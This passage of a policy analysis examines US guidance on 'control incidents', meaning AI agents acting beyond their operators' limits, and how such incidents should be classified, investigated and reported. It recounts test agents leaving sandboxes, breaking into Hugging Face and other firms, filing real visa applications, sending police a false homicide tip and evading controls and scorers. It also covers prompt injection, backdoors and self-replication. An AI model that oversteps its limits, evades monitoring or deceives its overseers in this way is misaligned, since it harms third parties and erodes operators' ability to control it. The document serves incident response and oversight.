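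The phrase **"explicit or implicit policies"** includes limits that nobody wrote down. The company with the billing program, for instance, never told its agent not to log in with a stranger's password. If only written rules counted, a developer could keep its agent's actions from counting as control incidents by giving vague instructions. But including unwritten limits means someone must decide afterwards what the operator would have wanted, and the damage may make the answer look more obvious than it was. In step 1.3, the agencies recommend clear instructions, which leave less to decide afterwards.

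The limit must also be meant to define the task or keep people in control. An agent that ignores a company's rule about polite emails has broken a policy, but probably not one meant to do either.

The agencies don't define "operator". Usually it is obvious who runs an agent and sets its limits, but it was less obvious in the tests that used Irregular's environment, because Irregular had built the environment and the AI companies had supplied the models. Irregular and the companies reportedly expected the tests to run differently. If one organization forbids internet access and the other expects it, an agent that goes online has broken a limit only if the operator is the one that forbids it.

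### The source of one incident and the target of the other

In a footnote, the agencies compare their definition with the one for a cybersecurity incident in US law, 44 U.S.C. 3552. An event can meet the legal definition in either of two ways:

- It "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or computer systems, and the law does not authorize it. A thief who copies a hospital's records harms their confidentiality, one who alters them harms their integrity, and one who locks the staff out harms their availability.
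- It violates the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies, or it poses an imminent threat of doing so.

The agencies call the AI system the source of a control incident, while the law defines a cybersecurity incident by its target, the data or computers at risk. An event can have both a source and a target, so it can be both kinds of incident.

At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon had proposed a similar division between AI "as the object" of an attack and AI "as the subject" that causes harm. Their second category included people who misuse a model, for example to help create a biological weapon, while the October definition of a control incident excludes deliberate misuse by an adversary. Their category also covered only events that had caused harm, which the October definition does not require.

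Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents overlap more than the footnote suggests. The agencies' list of possible control incidents "outside of cyber domains" includes unauthorized payments, but it also includes exploiting a misconfiguration that a person introduced by mistake, which is how many ordinary hacks begin. The second part of the legal definition adds to the overlap, because an agent that breaks its operator's limits will often break a security policy too. Under a literal reading of the law, most control incidents could also be cybersecurity incidents.

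The distinction is still useful to responders. If they start from the source instead of the target, they ask what else the agent has done, how many copies of it are running, and whether those copies can do the same thing elsewhere, rather than what the intruder reached and how to lock it out.

### Four cases

#### An agent files real visa applications

Anthropic's test model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a visa form, but it filed 20 applications on the real one. A State Department official told Axios that the model had used a form open to the public, once in May and 19 times in August, and that nobody had hacked or compromised the department's systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

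This looks like a control incident. Nobody had told the model to use the real website, and a request to fill out a practice form implies that the real one is off limits. The remaining doubt is whether the incident was "significant". Anthropic judged that the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact", but the model made 20 visa applications, each of which is a formal request to a government.

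Whether the filings were also a cybersecurity incident depends on which part of the legal definition applies. The model didn't steal information or disable a system, and the false applications did little harm to the integrity of the department's records because nobody processed them. Hoefer concludes that this was not a conventional cyber intrusion. But the White House task force called the events Anthropic had disclosed "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". If that is legally correct, the filings violated a law or a rule on acceptable use, which is enough to meet the second part of the definition.

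#### An agent breaks into an outside company

If an agent leaves its sandbox and enters another company's server without being instructed to, its operator has a control incident and the other company has a cybersecurity incident. The agencies give nearly the same example in their footnote.

The operator has the agent's instructions and a record of what it did, while the victim has a log of strange connections. Key Practices is mainly for the operator. In December, the security writer Parnes (2026) objected in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that Key Practices leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Victims do have the older guidance on cybersecurity incidents, which applies no matter who broke in, but it doesn't give them the operator's records.

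#### Planted text steers an agent

If a criminal hides the words "send your customer list to this address" on a web page, and a company's research agent reads them and obeys, the company has a cybersecurity incident because it has lost confidential information, but not a control incident, because an adversary directed the action.

#### An agent stops short of a limit

If an agent finds an open connection and tries to log in to an outside server, but a filter blocks the attempt, the event is a near-miss because the agent did not compromise the control. It may already be a cybersecurity incident, however, because the legal definition includes imminent threats. If an engineer closes the connection before the agent finds it, the event could still be a near-miss because the risk was foreseeable, but it would probably be neither a control incident nor a cybersecurity incident.

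| Case | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent files 20 real visa applications | Yes, if the filings were "significant" | Disputable: no hack, but possibly unlawful use |
| Agent breaks into a company on its own | Yes | Yes |
| Planted text makes an agent send out a customer list | No | Yes |
| Filter blocks an agent's forbidden login | No, a near-miss | Possibly, as an imminent threat |
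| Engineer closes the connection before the agent finds it | No, a near-miss | Probably not |

### Why exclude actions that an adversary directed?

The agencies don't give a reason for the exclusion. One possible reason, based on NIST's earlier work, is that NIST already planned to cover attacks on AI by updating its cybersecurity guidance. Raunak and Cihon listed prompt injection first among their examples of these attacks.

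The two kinds of event also need different remedies. After a prompt injection, the company should look for the attacker, block the planted text and warn others who use similar agents. If nobody told the agent to do what it did, the company should examine the agent, its task and its sandbox. Counting both together would make it harder to learn how often agents cross limits by themselves. Hoefer makes a similar point about jailbreaks, which can produce the same headlines as an agent acting alone but involve someone trying to make the system misbehave.

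Mixed cases are harder to classify. Suppose the criminal's address rejects the customer list, and the research agent then finds an employee's password and sends the list from that person's account. Nobody told it to use the password, so that step looks uninstructed under the main definition. But the agencies' footnote excludes actions "resulting from" a prompt injection, which could include everything the agent did afterwards. They write only that such actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, so the use of the password might still count as part of one. A sensible developer would record the injection as an attack and the use of the password as a possible control incident, because blocking the planted text would not fix the agent's willingness to use other people's passwords.

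The footnote also treats the actions of an intentionally backdoored model as instructed. A model has a backdoor if someone has tampered with it so that a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, makes it behave harmfully. The attacker may have done this a year before an innocent user types the phrase by chance. The agencies' approach still makes sense, since the attacker chose the behavior, but the developer may not discover the backdoor until long after classifying the event.

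Agents can also direct each other, as OpenAI's agents could on their message board. An agent that follows another agent's post has received a kind of instruction, but not from its operator or, presumably, an adversary, so its action still counts as uninstructed. If a criminal had taken over the agent that wrote the post, the same action would fall outside the definition.

In practice, nobody can apply the test at the start of an incident. In July, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had broken in or what anyone had told them. A developer that sees its agent attacking a third party should stop the agent before classifying the event.

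### The NSA's press release uses a different test

In its press release, the NSA (2026) instead defined control incidents by their "real-world impacts" and by "the user's intent". This definition is easier to understand than the formal one, but it would classify several cases differently.

Under the NSA's wording, the prompt injection counts as a control incident because the user did not intend to send a customer list to a criminal. An agent that switches off its own log inside a sandbox might not count, because nothing has happened outside it, even though this is the sort of early warning a developer most needs to record.

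The change from "operator" to "user" matters when the two want different things. Suppose a bank runs an agent that is only allowed to read accounts, and a clerk asks it to move money. If the agent gets around the restriction, it has done what its user intended, so by the NSA's wording there is no control incident. Under the formal definition there probably is one, unless the clerk's request counts as the bank's instruction or the clerk counts as an adversary.

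The press release doesn't replace the definition in the document, which the NSA also signed. But a busy network defender might read only the release, then report prompt injections and ignore an agent that evades oversight while staying inside the organization's network.

### Near-misses come from safety engineering

The legal definition of a cybersecurity incident includes imminent threats, so it has no separate category for close calls. Key Practices does have one, an idea long used in safety engineering. Pilots and air traffic controllers, for example, have been able to report hazards and close calls confidentially to a NASA-run system since 1976. A near collision may have the same cause as an actual one, and investigators can learn that cause without anyone dying.

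Cybersecurity specialists had tried to borrow from aviation before. The Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* presents the findings of a 2021 Harvard workshop on creating a body to investigate cyber incidents, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The organizers wanted to produce a research agenda, but interest from Congress and the Biden administration led them to address current policy too.

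Hoefer says near-misses are valuable because they can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident reveals what failed once. This argument is strong for AI agents because serious accidents are still few and developers run the same agents many times.

The agencies' definition of a near-miss could cover many events. An event qualifies if it carried a "reasonably foreseeable" risk of becoming a control incident, and elsewhere the agencies tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Almost every misconfigured sandbox could therefore count as a near-miss, even if the agent inside never found the fault. Aviation handles a similar problem by recording many small reports and investigating only some.

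Developers may also have to search for near-misses long after they happen. By September, Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). All four tests came from the same outside partner. An alarm on the network connection could have caught the problem during the first of them.

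### The cause may be inside the model

In an ordinary break-in, an investigator can often trace the damage to a specific flaw, such as a weak password or an unpatched program. Investigators can trace part of a control incident the same way. At Anthropic, the connection was open and the instructions wrongly said the models were offline. Neither fact explains why Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognizing that the company was real, while another model stopped.

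Hoefer reports that Key Practices calls for developers to reconstruct what their agents did and find the root cause. Reconstruction mostly requires good records. Finding the root cause can be much harder, because it may be a tendency that the model acquired in training and that no line of code contains. A model's written reasoning can offer clues, but it may leave out what influenced the decision. OpenAI and the outside researchers who read its agents' transcripts initially gave different accounts of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

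The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute studied this problem in its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (January 2026). The institute builds on NIST's SP 800-61 but points out that NIST wrote it for conventional information systems. With AI, causes are harder to find because models, data and outside services depend on each other, and the same model may behave differently when investigators repeat the test.

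The institute judges AI systems by two criteria, observability and controllability. Observability includes following a system's internal state and data as it runs. A system can have both, one or neither. The institute expects staff who can control a system but not observe it to respond too strongly, because they don't know the cause of an incident.

OpenAI's experience suggests that leaders can also respond too weakly. In early July, its leaders restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. Poor observability can lead to overreaction or underreaction, and the pressure to resume work makes underreacting more likely at an AI developer.

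The institute also argues that AI systems change during operation, though some agents change less than this suggests. A finished model's weights normally stay the same while it works, but its notes, tools and sources of information may change. During training, the weights themselves change, so investigators may need a saved copy of the exact model that caused the incident.

Japan's institute defines an "AI incident" as behavior that departs from ethical norms or safety standards in unexpected ways, beyond the level of risk that society or an organization accepts. The definition doesn't depend on who gave the instruction, so the mixed cases above, such as prompt injection, can qualify too. But companies may disagree more about whether an agent violated ethical norms than about whether it left its sandbox. The institute adds that staff often identify an AI incident as a cybersecurity incident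 at first and discover AI's role later, as happened at Hugging Face.

### Removing the cause and restarting

A security team eradicates an ordinary intrusion by deleting the malicious program, closing the stolen account and repairing the flaw. A developer can also repair a flaw in its sandbox, but it cannot delete a model's tendency to take forbidden shortcuts. That tendency depends on the model's weights, which may number in the billions or more, and the developer cannot assume that only a small group of them is responsible.

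More training may reduce the behavior, but it may also change other behavior, so the developer has to test the model again. Stricter instructions take less work but work only if the model follows them. The developer can also stop using the model, as OpenAI did when it quarantined the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

The seventh practice in the October document avoids part of this problem, because a developer can verify and strengthen containment without proving that the model has changed. This is reasonable for a test environment, since a developer may be running the test because it doesn't trust the model.

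A developer that wants to prove the model itself is safe needs many clean runs. Suppose an agent breaks out in one run in 1,000 on average. The chance that it behaves well in all *n* independent runs is 0.999 to the power of *n*, which is still about 37 percent after 1,000 runs and falls below 5 percent only after about 3,000.

It takes many more clean runs to test for rarer failures. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If that were the true rate, a developer would need about 70,000 clean runs for the same confidence. The real calculation would be more complicated, because most of Anthropic's tests did not give the model the same opportunity to break in, and the rate was presumably higher among those that did.

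Clean runs may also be weaker evidence of safety than they appear. In their RAND report on loss of control, Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in testing than in real use. They recommend that developers build validated safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can combine test results with evidence about the sandbox's strength and the monitoring's quality, so the developer doesn't have to rely on the model's good behavior alone, though someone independent still has to check the argument.

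### How serious is a control incident?

According to the October document, the severity of a control incident depends on factors such as its impact, which cybersecurity teams already measure, and the uninstructed actions themselves.

An incident's severity can depend on whether it is judged by the harm it caused or by what it reveals about the agent. An agent that disables its monitor in an empty sandbox has harmed nobody, but it may do the same in a hospital. Another agent may cause an expensive outage through a misunderstanding. The outage did more harm, but disabling the monitor may be more worrying because of what it reveals about the agent.

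What the agent knew could also matter. Google's Gemini reportedly stopped each attack when it realized that the company was real, and Opus 4.7 did not. The victims' losses might be similar, but Opus 4.7's developer has more reason to worry about its model. Anyone designing a common scale would have to decide how much weight to give evidence of what an agent knew, which is harder to verify than a count of stolen records.

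Developers and governments can disagree about how severe an incident is. Anthropic rated the actions in its October report, including the visa applications, "significantly less severe" than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. That ranking seems fair as far as hacking is concerned. White House officials, who were dealing with false submissions to public agencies, reacted more sharply. In another of those cases, a model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Such a tip requires no hacking skill, but it could lead detectives to investigate an innocent person.

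#### When an incident becomes an emergency

Somani and colleagues instead approach severity by starting with possible catastrophes. They list deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication as warning signs that researchers have already found in advanced models.

Their report identifies several gaps that Key Practices only partly fills. In July 2025, governments and developers had no common framework for analyzing loss of control, no agreement on its best warning signs, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Key Practices provides a shared definition of a smaller event, the control incident, but not yet a severity scale. Developers therefore still have no agreed point at which a control incident becomes a matter for the country's emergency planners rather than their own security staff.

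The RAND framing also exposes ordinary incident response's assumption that defenders keep control of enough equipment to respond. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. They want governments to track computing resources. They also want developers to prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a system, and to rehearse deciding when to escalate. None of the summer's breaches came close to this scenario. OpenAI's agents took over one of Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI could still turn the agents off.

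### Would ordinary security have been enough?

Several security specialists think the problem is less new than it looks. In a September article, Johnson quoted Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a vice president at the security company SentinelOne, who took the break-ins seriously but complained that people were using cybersecurity "as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". Most of the specialists in the article believed that established security principles could largely control the threat.

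The summer's incidents are good evidence for conventional security controls. Most of the tests that went wrong used an internet connection that should have been closed. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the visa applications with another conventional control, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. A model that cannot reach the State Department's website cannot file an application there, whatever tendencies it has.

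The best response to the difficulties described above is to keep the agent from reaching anything that matters. The developer then doesn't need to understand the agent's motives, retrain it or prove it safe.

The specialists and some AI safety researchers disagree most about agents that copy themselves. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, said that people could not "unplug" a frontier model after its release because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, a former information security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, saw "zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models doing this. He argued that these models need specialized machines, effectively supercomputers, that exist almost only in data centers.

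Tait's argument is convincing for home computers but weaker for data centers, where an agent with stolen credentials might be able to use someone else's suitable machines. The weights would be a very large file to move, though, which gives a monitor a good chance to notice. An agent can also do harm without copying itself. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computers that OpenAI was paying for.

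Somani and colleagues call firewalls, malware detection and similar safeguards "essential" but possibly "insufficient". For tests in a sandbox, the evidence from 2026 mostly supports calling them essential, because simple precautions were missing. The main evidence that they may be insufficient is that OpenAI's agents defeated controls that were in place.

There is also less reason to rely on familiar controls outside the sandbox. A developer loses little by cutting off the internet in a test of hacking skill, but doing so makes it harder to learn how an agent behaves on real websites. A customer who buys an agent to book travel or file forms needs it to have internet access. The customer can restrict the agent to approved websites, but that will not stop it from submitting the wrong form on one of them.

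## Whom should a developer tell, and what happens to the report?

After a control incident, a developer has up to three audiences to inform. NIST, NSA and CISA devote one practice to each: coordinate with affected parties (practice 8), notify government (practice 9), and share information publicly (practice 10). All three are voluntary. Existing and upcoming binding rules mostly apply to victims of break-ins or to AI incidents far more serious than those of summer 2026, so a developer whose agent breaks into a company will often have no specific duty to report it to the federal government.

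### Victims, officials and the public

The victim usually needs to be told first, because it may still be exposed. If the billing company's agent was on another firm's server overnight, that firm needs to know when the agent got in, which accounts it used, what it copied or changed, and whether it left any programs running. The operator may be able to answer from its own records within hours, while the victim could need weeks to work it out from its logs and might not know to look. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed an intrusion.

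The word "coordinate" in practice 8 implies more than sending a notice. Victims have information that the developer lacks, such as which of their files the agent damaged. The agencies plan for this in step 2.3, where the developer's inbound channel takes information from affected third parties as well as reports of new incidents.

Hoefer reports that practice 9 of Key Practices gives developers a way to tell all three agencies about near-misses as well as incidents. NIST's center could turn a report of an agent's behavior into a test for other models, CISA could help a water utility that the agent had entered, and the NSA could warn defense contractors. A developer that doesn't yet know which systems its agent has entered can't choose sensibly among the agencies, so a single address that sent the report to all three would be more useful.

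The developer also has to judge whether an incident is serious enough to report. The agencies write that some practices may not apply to every incident, depending on its severity, but they have not yet published a common severity scale.

In its October 20 press release, the NSA (2026) expects organizations that follow the guidance to be better placed to "report on any incidents" during testing, but it doesn't say where to send a report, when it is due, or what the agencies will do with it. Its summary of the practices' purpose lists preparing, detecting, responding and recovering, but not reporting.

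Hoefer notes that developers are supposed to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter and to prepare an after-action report, a written review of what happened and what to change. Hoefer expects a collection of these reports to help standards bodies learn which precautions work and insurers learn which controls reduce risk. Someone must first collect and compare the reports, but in November NIST still listed the sharing of incident information as an area for future work.

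The best argument for practice 10 is what happened in July. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began the search that found the open connection at the testing firm Irregular. Irregular says all the labs involved knew of the problem by the end of the month. One company's announcement seems to have helped several others find or fix a fault that had gone unnoticed since at least April. A confidential report to a government agency might have had the same effect, but only if the agency had understood why it mattered and warned others within days.

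Publishing too early can also do harm. If a company hasn't yet fixed the flaw that let a developer's agent in, criminals could use the developer's description to get in the same way. Security researchers normally tell the owner about a flaw first and publish after it is fixed, and the same order would suit control incidents.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A developer may not detect an incident until long after it happens, which delays any report. Hoefer writes that an Anthropic model under test sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July, that Anthropic detected it in late September, and that the department heard about the incident in early October. The police criticized the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

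There were really three delays:

| Delay | Start and end | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| To detection | July to late September | Two to three months |
| To notifying the victim | Late September to early October | Probably no more than two weeks |
| To notifying the federal government | Late September to October 9 at the latest | Probably no more than two and a half weeks |

The last date is the latest possible one, because news of the White House task force's response to Anthropic's disclosures appeared on October 9. It is unclear whether federal officials or the Philadelphia police heard first.

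Most of the delay in telling the police came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Reporting deadlines generally start when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe that one has happened, so under a strict 72-hour deadline the police would have known only a week or two sooner. An alarm that sounded whenever a test model submitted a form to an outside website could have saved more than two months. That time matters because detectives are most likely to act on a tip soon after they receive it.

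The police had little chance of detecting the false tip themselves, because it came through the proper channel and looked like any other tip. Hugging Face, by contrast, could see an intruder in its systems. When an agent does harm without hacking, the operator may be the only one who can discover that an AI system was responsible. Practices 3 and 4, on monitoring, therefore matter more to victims of this kind of harm than any rule about notices.

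A company may delay telling a victim while it confirms what happened, finds the right person to call, and has its lawyers check the message. It may delay telling the government because it first has to find out which office takes such reports. In the Philadelphia case, the victim was also part of a government. Telling a city's police satisfies practice 8, but nobody at NIST, the NSA or CISA learns of the incident unless the police or the developer passes the news on.

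### Would an uninstructed act count under other rules?

#### CISA's incident form

CISA already accepts reports of cybersecurity incidents through an online form. In November 2026 it added detail to the form based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The update is also meant to remove duplicate questions, make the answers more accurate and help analysts decide which reports to read first (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*).

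A company could use this form to report a break-in by an agent without knowing that the intruder was an agent. The catalog includes guessing passwords and using stolen credentials, which are the same techniques whether a criminal or a model uses them. Reports would also be valuable for spotting linked attacks. In the tests that used Irregular's environment, models from three developers broke into at least seven organizations. If all of those victims had filed reports, CISA's analysts might have seen a pattern before the developers did. But many of the victims didn't notice the attacks, so they couldn't have reported them.

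The form suits the developer less well. A developer would be describing something its own product did to someone else, and the most important part of the account is why the agent did it. A catalog of hacking techniques doesn't cover that, and the false homicide tip involved no hacking technique.

#### The unfinished rule for critical infrastructure

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, after the government had long relied on companies to report attacks voluntarily. Once CISA's rule under the act takes effect, companies in critical sectors will have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA missed Congress's deadline for the rule, and a shutdown of the Department of Homeland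 Security interrupted its meetings with industry.

September then passed without a final rule. Late that month, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reported that key details were still uncertain. CISA has since sent the text to the White House budget office for review, the usual last step before publication, and companies had a final chance to argue for changes, according to Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. On November 10 the rule was still awaiting that review.

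The act puts the duty to report on the company that experiences the incident. If an uninstructed agent disrupted the controls of a power plant, the plant's owner would probably have to report it, because the duty depends on the damage and does not require a human attacker. The agent's developer would not have to report the same event unless its own systems had suffered a substantial incident too. So even when the rule is in force, it would not require OpenAI to report an attack on Hugging Face merely because OpenAI's agents had carried it out.

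The government could therefore miss an AI company's involvement. The plant's owner could describe the damage within 72 hours without knowing about the company, and the developer could stay silent about its role. If both had to report, CISA could match their accounts.

#### The task force's separate process

The White House's Super Intelligence Force has made the broadest demand, which is for immediate disclosure of incidents. It has left the design of the process to Emil Michael, an under secretary of war. An act that nobody instructed the agent to take would clearly count, since the Force made its demand in response to Anthropic's unintended actions. Breaches, hacks and jailbreaks count too, so a developer doesn't have to work out who instructed the agent before reporting an incident.

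This could be the fastest route, because the difficult classification can wait. But "immediately" is hard to apply while a company is still trying to understand what happened, and a task force's demand doesn't carry the penalties of a statute. Hoefer wrote on November 3 that parts of the government were still "building the machinery" for reports. Later that month the Force was discussing how to get attacked companies in critical sectors to report, which would overlap with CISA's rule.

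The two federal routes are also run by different offices. If Michael's office sets up one address and CISA, the NSA and NIST keep their own, a developer could have to explain an incident four times in its first hours, or could tell one office and assume that the others know.

#### California and New York

State law comes closest to a binding duty on the developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

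California's definition does cover models that act without instructions, but only in serious cases. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. So does harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law uses for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. A fourth category requires no injury. It applies when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

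Of the summer's incidents, the Hugging Face attack comes closest to that fourth category. OpenAI's agents defeated the controls on their internet access and aimed to fool an automatic scorer. Lawyers could still argue about whether this counted as deceiving OpenAI and whether it made a catastrophe more likely. The visa applications and the false tip fall well short of the category's requirements.

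New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, and its definitions largely follow California's. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

| Route | Who reports | Deadline | Does an uninstructed agent's act count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Practices | The developer, voluntarily | None with legal force | Yes, and near-misses too |
| CISA's form | Usually the victim, voluntarily for most private companies | None for voluntary reports | Yes, if it harms data or systems |
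| CIRCIA rule (unfinished) | The victim, if it is in a critical sector | 72 hours | Yes, if the damage is substantial |
| White House task force | The developer | "Immediately" | Yes |
| California | The developer of a very large model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Only in severe cases |
| New York (from 2027) | The developer of a very large model | 72 hours | Only in severe cases |

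Of the six reporting routes, Key Practices covers the most events but is the least binding. It is the only one written specifically for control incidents and the only one that clearly includes near-misses.

### Could a candid report be used against the developer?

The more candid a report is, the more useful it is to someone suing the company. Hoefer points out that a good report may record exactly what failed, when the company found out, and what its engineers knew at the time. That would interest a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor as much as a safety researcher. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to report late, say little, or leave out warnings that staff ignored, which are the part other developers most need to read.

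The three agencies can't remove this risk by themselves, because voluntary guidance does not change what a court may see. Congress can remove it, as it already has for some cybersecurity information.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of a cyber threat, and it restricts how regulators may use what the government receives. These protections are unreliable because the act lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress then revived it for only a few months at a time. An extension passed in early 2026 ran only to September 30, 2026, sixteen days before the agencies published Key Practices. To rely on the act after that extension, a developer would first have to confirm that Congress had renewed it again.

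Even when it is in force, the act is poorly suited to control incidents. It covers methods of defeating security controls, so a description of how an agent got past a firewall would probably qualify, but an account of why engineers dismissed an early warning probably would not.

CIRCIA offers stronger protection. Governments generally may not take enforcement action against a company using information obtained solely from its report to CISA, and courts may not admit the report as evidence. Congress extended these protections to voluntary reports of cyber incidents. A developer might be safer reporting to CISA than to NIST's center or the NSA, since the protections are written for reports to CISA. This would be one practical benefit of CISA's co-authorship, though a false tip or a visa application may not count as a "cyber incident".

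Australia makes a simpler promise. Under a "limited use obligation", information that an organization voluntarily gives the country's cyber agency about an incident cannot be used for regulatory purposes, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). The agency also says that it uses reports to help the organization, look for trends, and update its advice, so a developer can weigh the risks of reporting against the benefits. However, the obligation as the agency describes it concerns regulators, so it might not reassure a company that mainly fears a lawsuit from the victim.

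Complete protection would make all the facts about a reported incident unusable in court, so a careless developer could escape responsibility by being the first to report it. The American laws avoid this by protecting the report but not the underlying evidence. A victim can still ask a court for the agent's logs. Similarly, US aviation regulators don't use pilots' confidential reports to NASA to punish them, but this protection excludes accidents and crimes.

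Staying silent also protects a developer less than it might expect. After the Hugging Face breach, Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, and they did not need a confidential report to do so. A developer that conceals an incident may later have to explain both the incident and the concealment. The liability objection is therefore a good reason to protect reports by law, but a weaker reason to withhold them.

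### Do the victims get enough help?

Parnes, who considers victims "dangerously exposed" under Key Practices, co-founded Mitiga, which is paid to detect and respond to break-ins at firms that use cloud services. Mitiga stands to gain customers if potential victims decide they must protect themselves. The complaint can still be right, and the events of the summer give it some support.

Under a voluntary system, the operator decides whether and when to tell the victim. It has a conflict of interest, because the details that would help the victim most, such as what the agent copied and how long the operator took to notice, would also help the victim sue. An operator worried about a lawsuit may send a short letter saying that it has "identified unusual activity" and let the other firm work out the rest.

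The agencies would presumably reply that they wrote Key Practices for developers, and that practice 8 at least makes victims part of the developer's plan. Victims also have CISA's help and the older guidance on break-ins. This reply has some merit, because a victim has to follow much the same steps whoever the intruder was, and a separate manual for companies attacked by agents would repeat most of the older guidance.

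A more useful addition would be a standard list of what an operator should hand over within the first day: the times of access, the accounts and network addresses involved, the data the agent reached, and the name of an engineer to call. CISA could also receive the operator's full account and pass the technical details to the victim, which would ease some of the operator's fear of dealing directly with a possible plaintiff.

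That depends on CISA having the staff to do it. If CISA can't respond, it matters less how promptly a developer reports. *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), testimony to two House subcommittees, uses three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage to argue that Congress needs to strengthen the country's institutions for handling such events. Leiserson leads the cybersecurity center at the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit.

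### A legal duty to report, or more reports of close calls

Some researchers want to replace voluntary notice with a legal duty. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a three-phase system, modeled partly on those in aviation and nuclear power. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would have to write a "national security case". After an incident, the company would have to notify a government agency, which would then take part in changing the company's security and safety procedures.

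The third phase differs most from Key Practices, which has the developer repair its own sandbox and decide for itself when to resume. Under the 2025 proposal, a report would lead to outside scrutiny of the repair. After OpenAI's outage in early July, for example, a government engineer might have asked what the agents had been doing. But that would have required OpenAI to recognize the outage as an incident, which it did not do.

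Aviation and nuclear power show that companies can meet short reporting deadlines. US nuclear plants must notify their regulator of the most urgent events within an hour, and airlines must tell accident investigators about a crash immediately. But both industries have regulators with expert staff and decades of agreement about what counts as an event, and AI doesn't have either yet. The proposal also ties its first phase to a model's release, while the breaches of summer 2026 happened during tests, some of them on unreleased models. A legal duty based on the proposal would have to start before release.

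Hoefer reports that GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, recommends extending incident reporting to near-misses and finding ways to encourage companies to report early and candidly. Key Practices already follows the first recommendation by defining near-misses and including them in its reporting channels. It can do less about the second, because candor depends largely on legal protections that the agencies can't grant.

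Near-misses and serious incidents probably shouldn't go through the same process. NIST's May workshop slides separate continuous information sharing from formal incident reporting, and a near-miss such as a misconfigured sandbox that no agent exploited belongs under information sharing. If developers had to report every near-miss within 72 hours, they would overwhelm CISA with reports or, more likely, stop looking for near-misses.

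Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers who want to harmonize the many cyber reporting rules should tie each one to a public purpose. For control incidents, this would help settle the deadlines. If the purpose is to protect a victim, the victim and CISA need a few technical facts within hours, even if some turn out to be wrong. If it is to learn why agents cross limits, NIST's center needs a full account, and it is worth waiting several weeks for a good one. A regulator that wants to hold a company responsible needs evidence it can use in court, which a confidential report is designed not to provide. A single form with a single deadline would serve at least one of these purposes badly.
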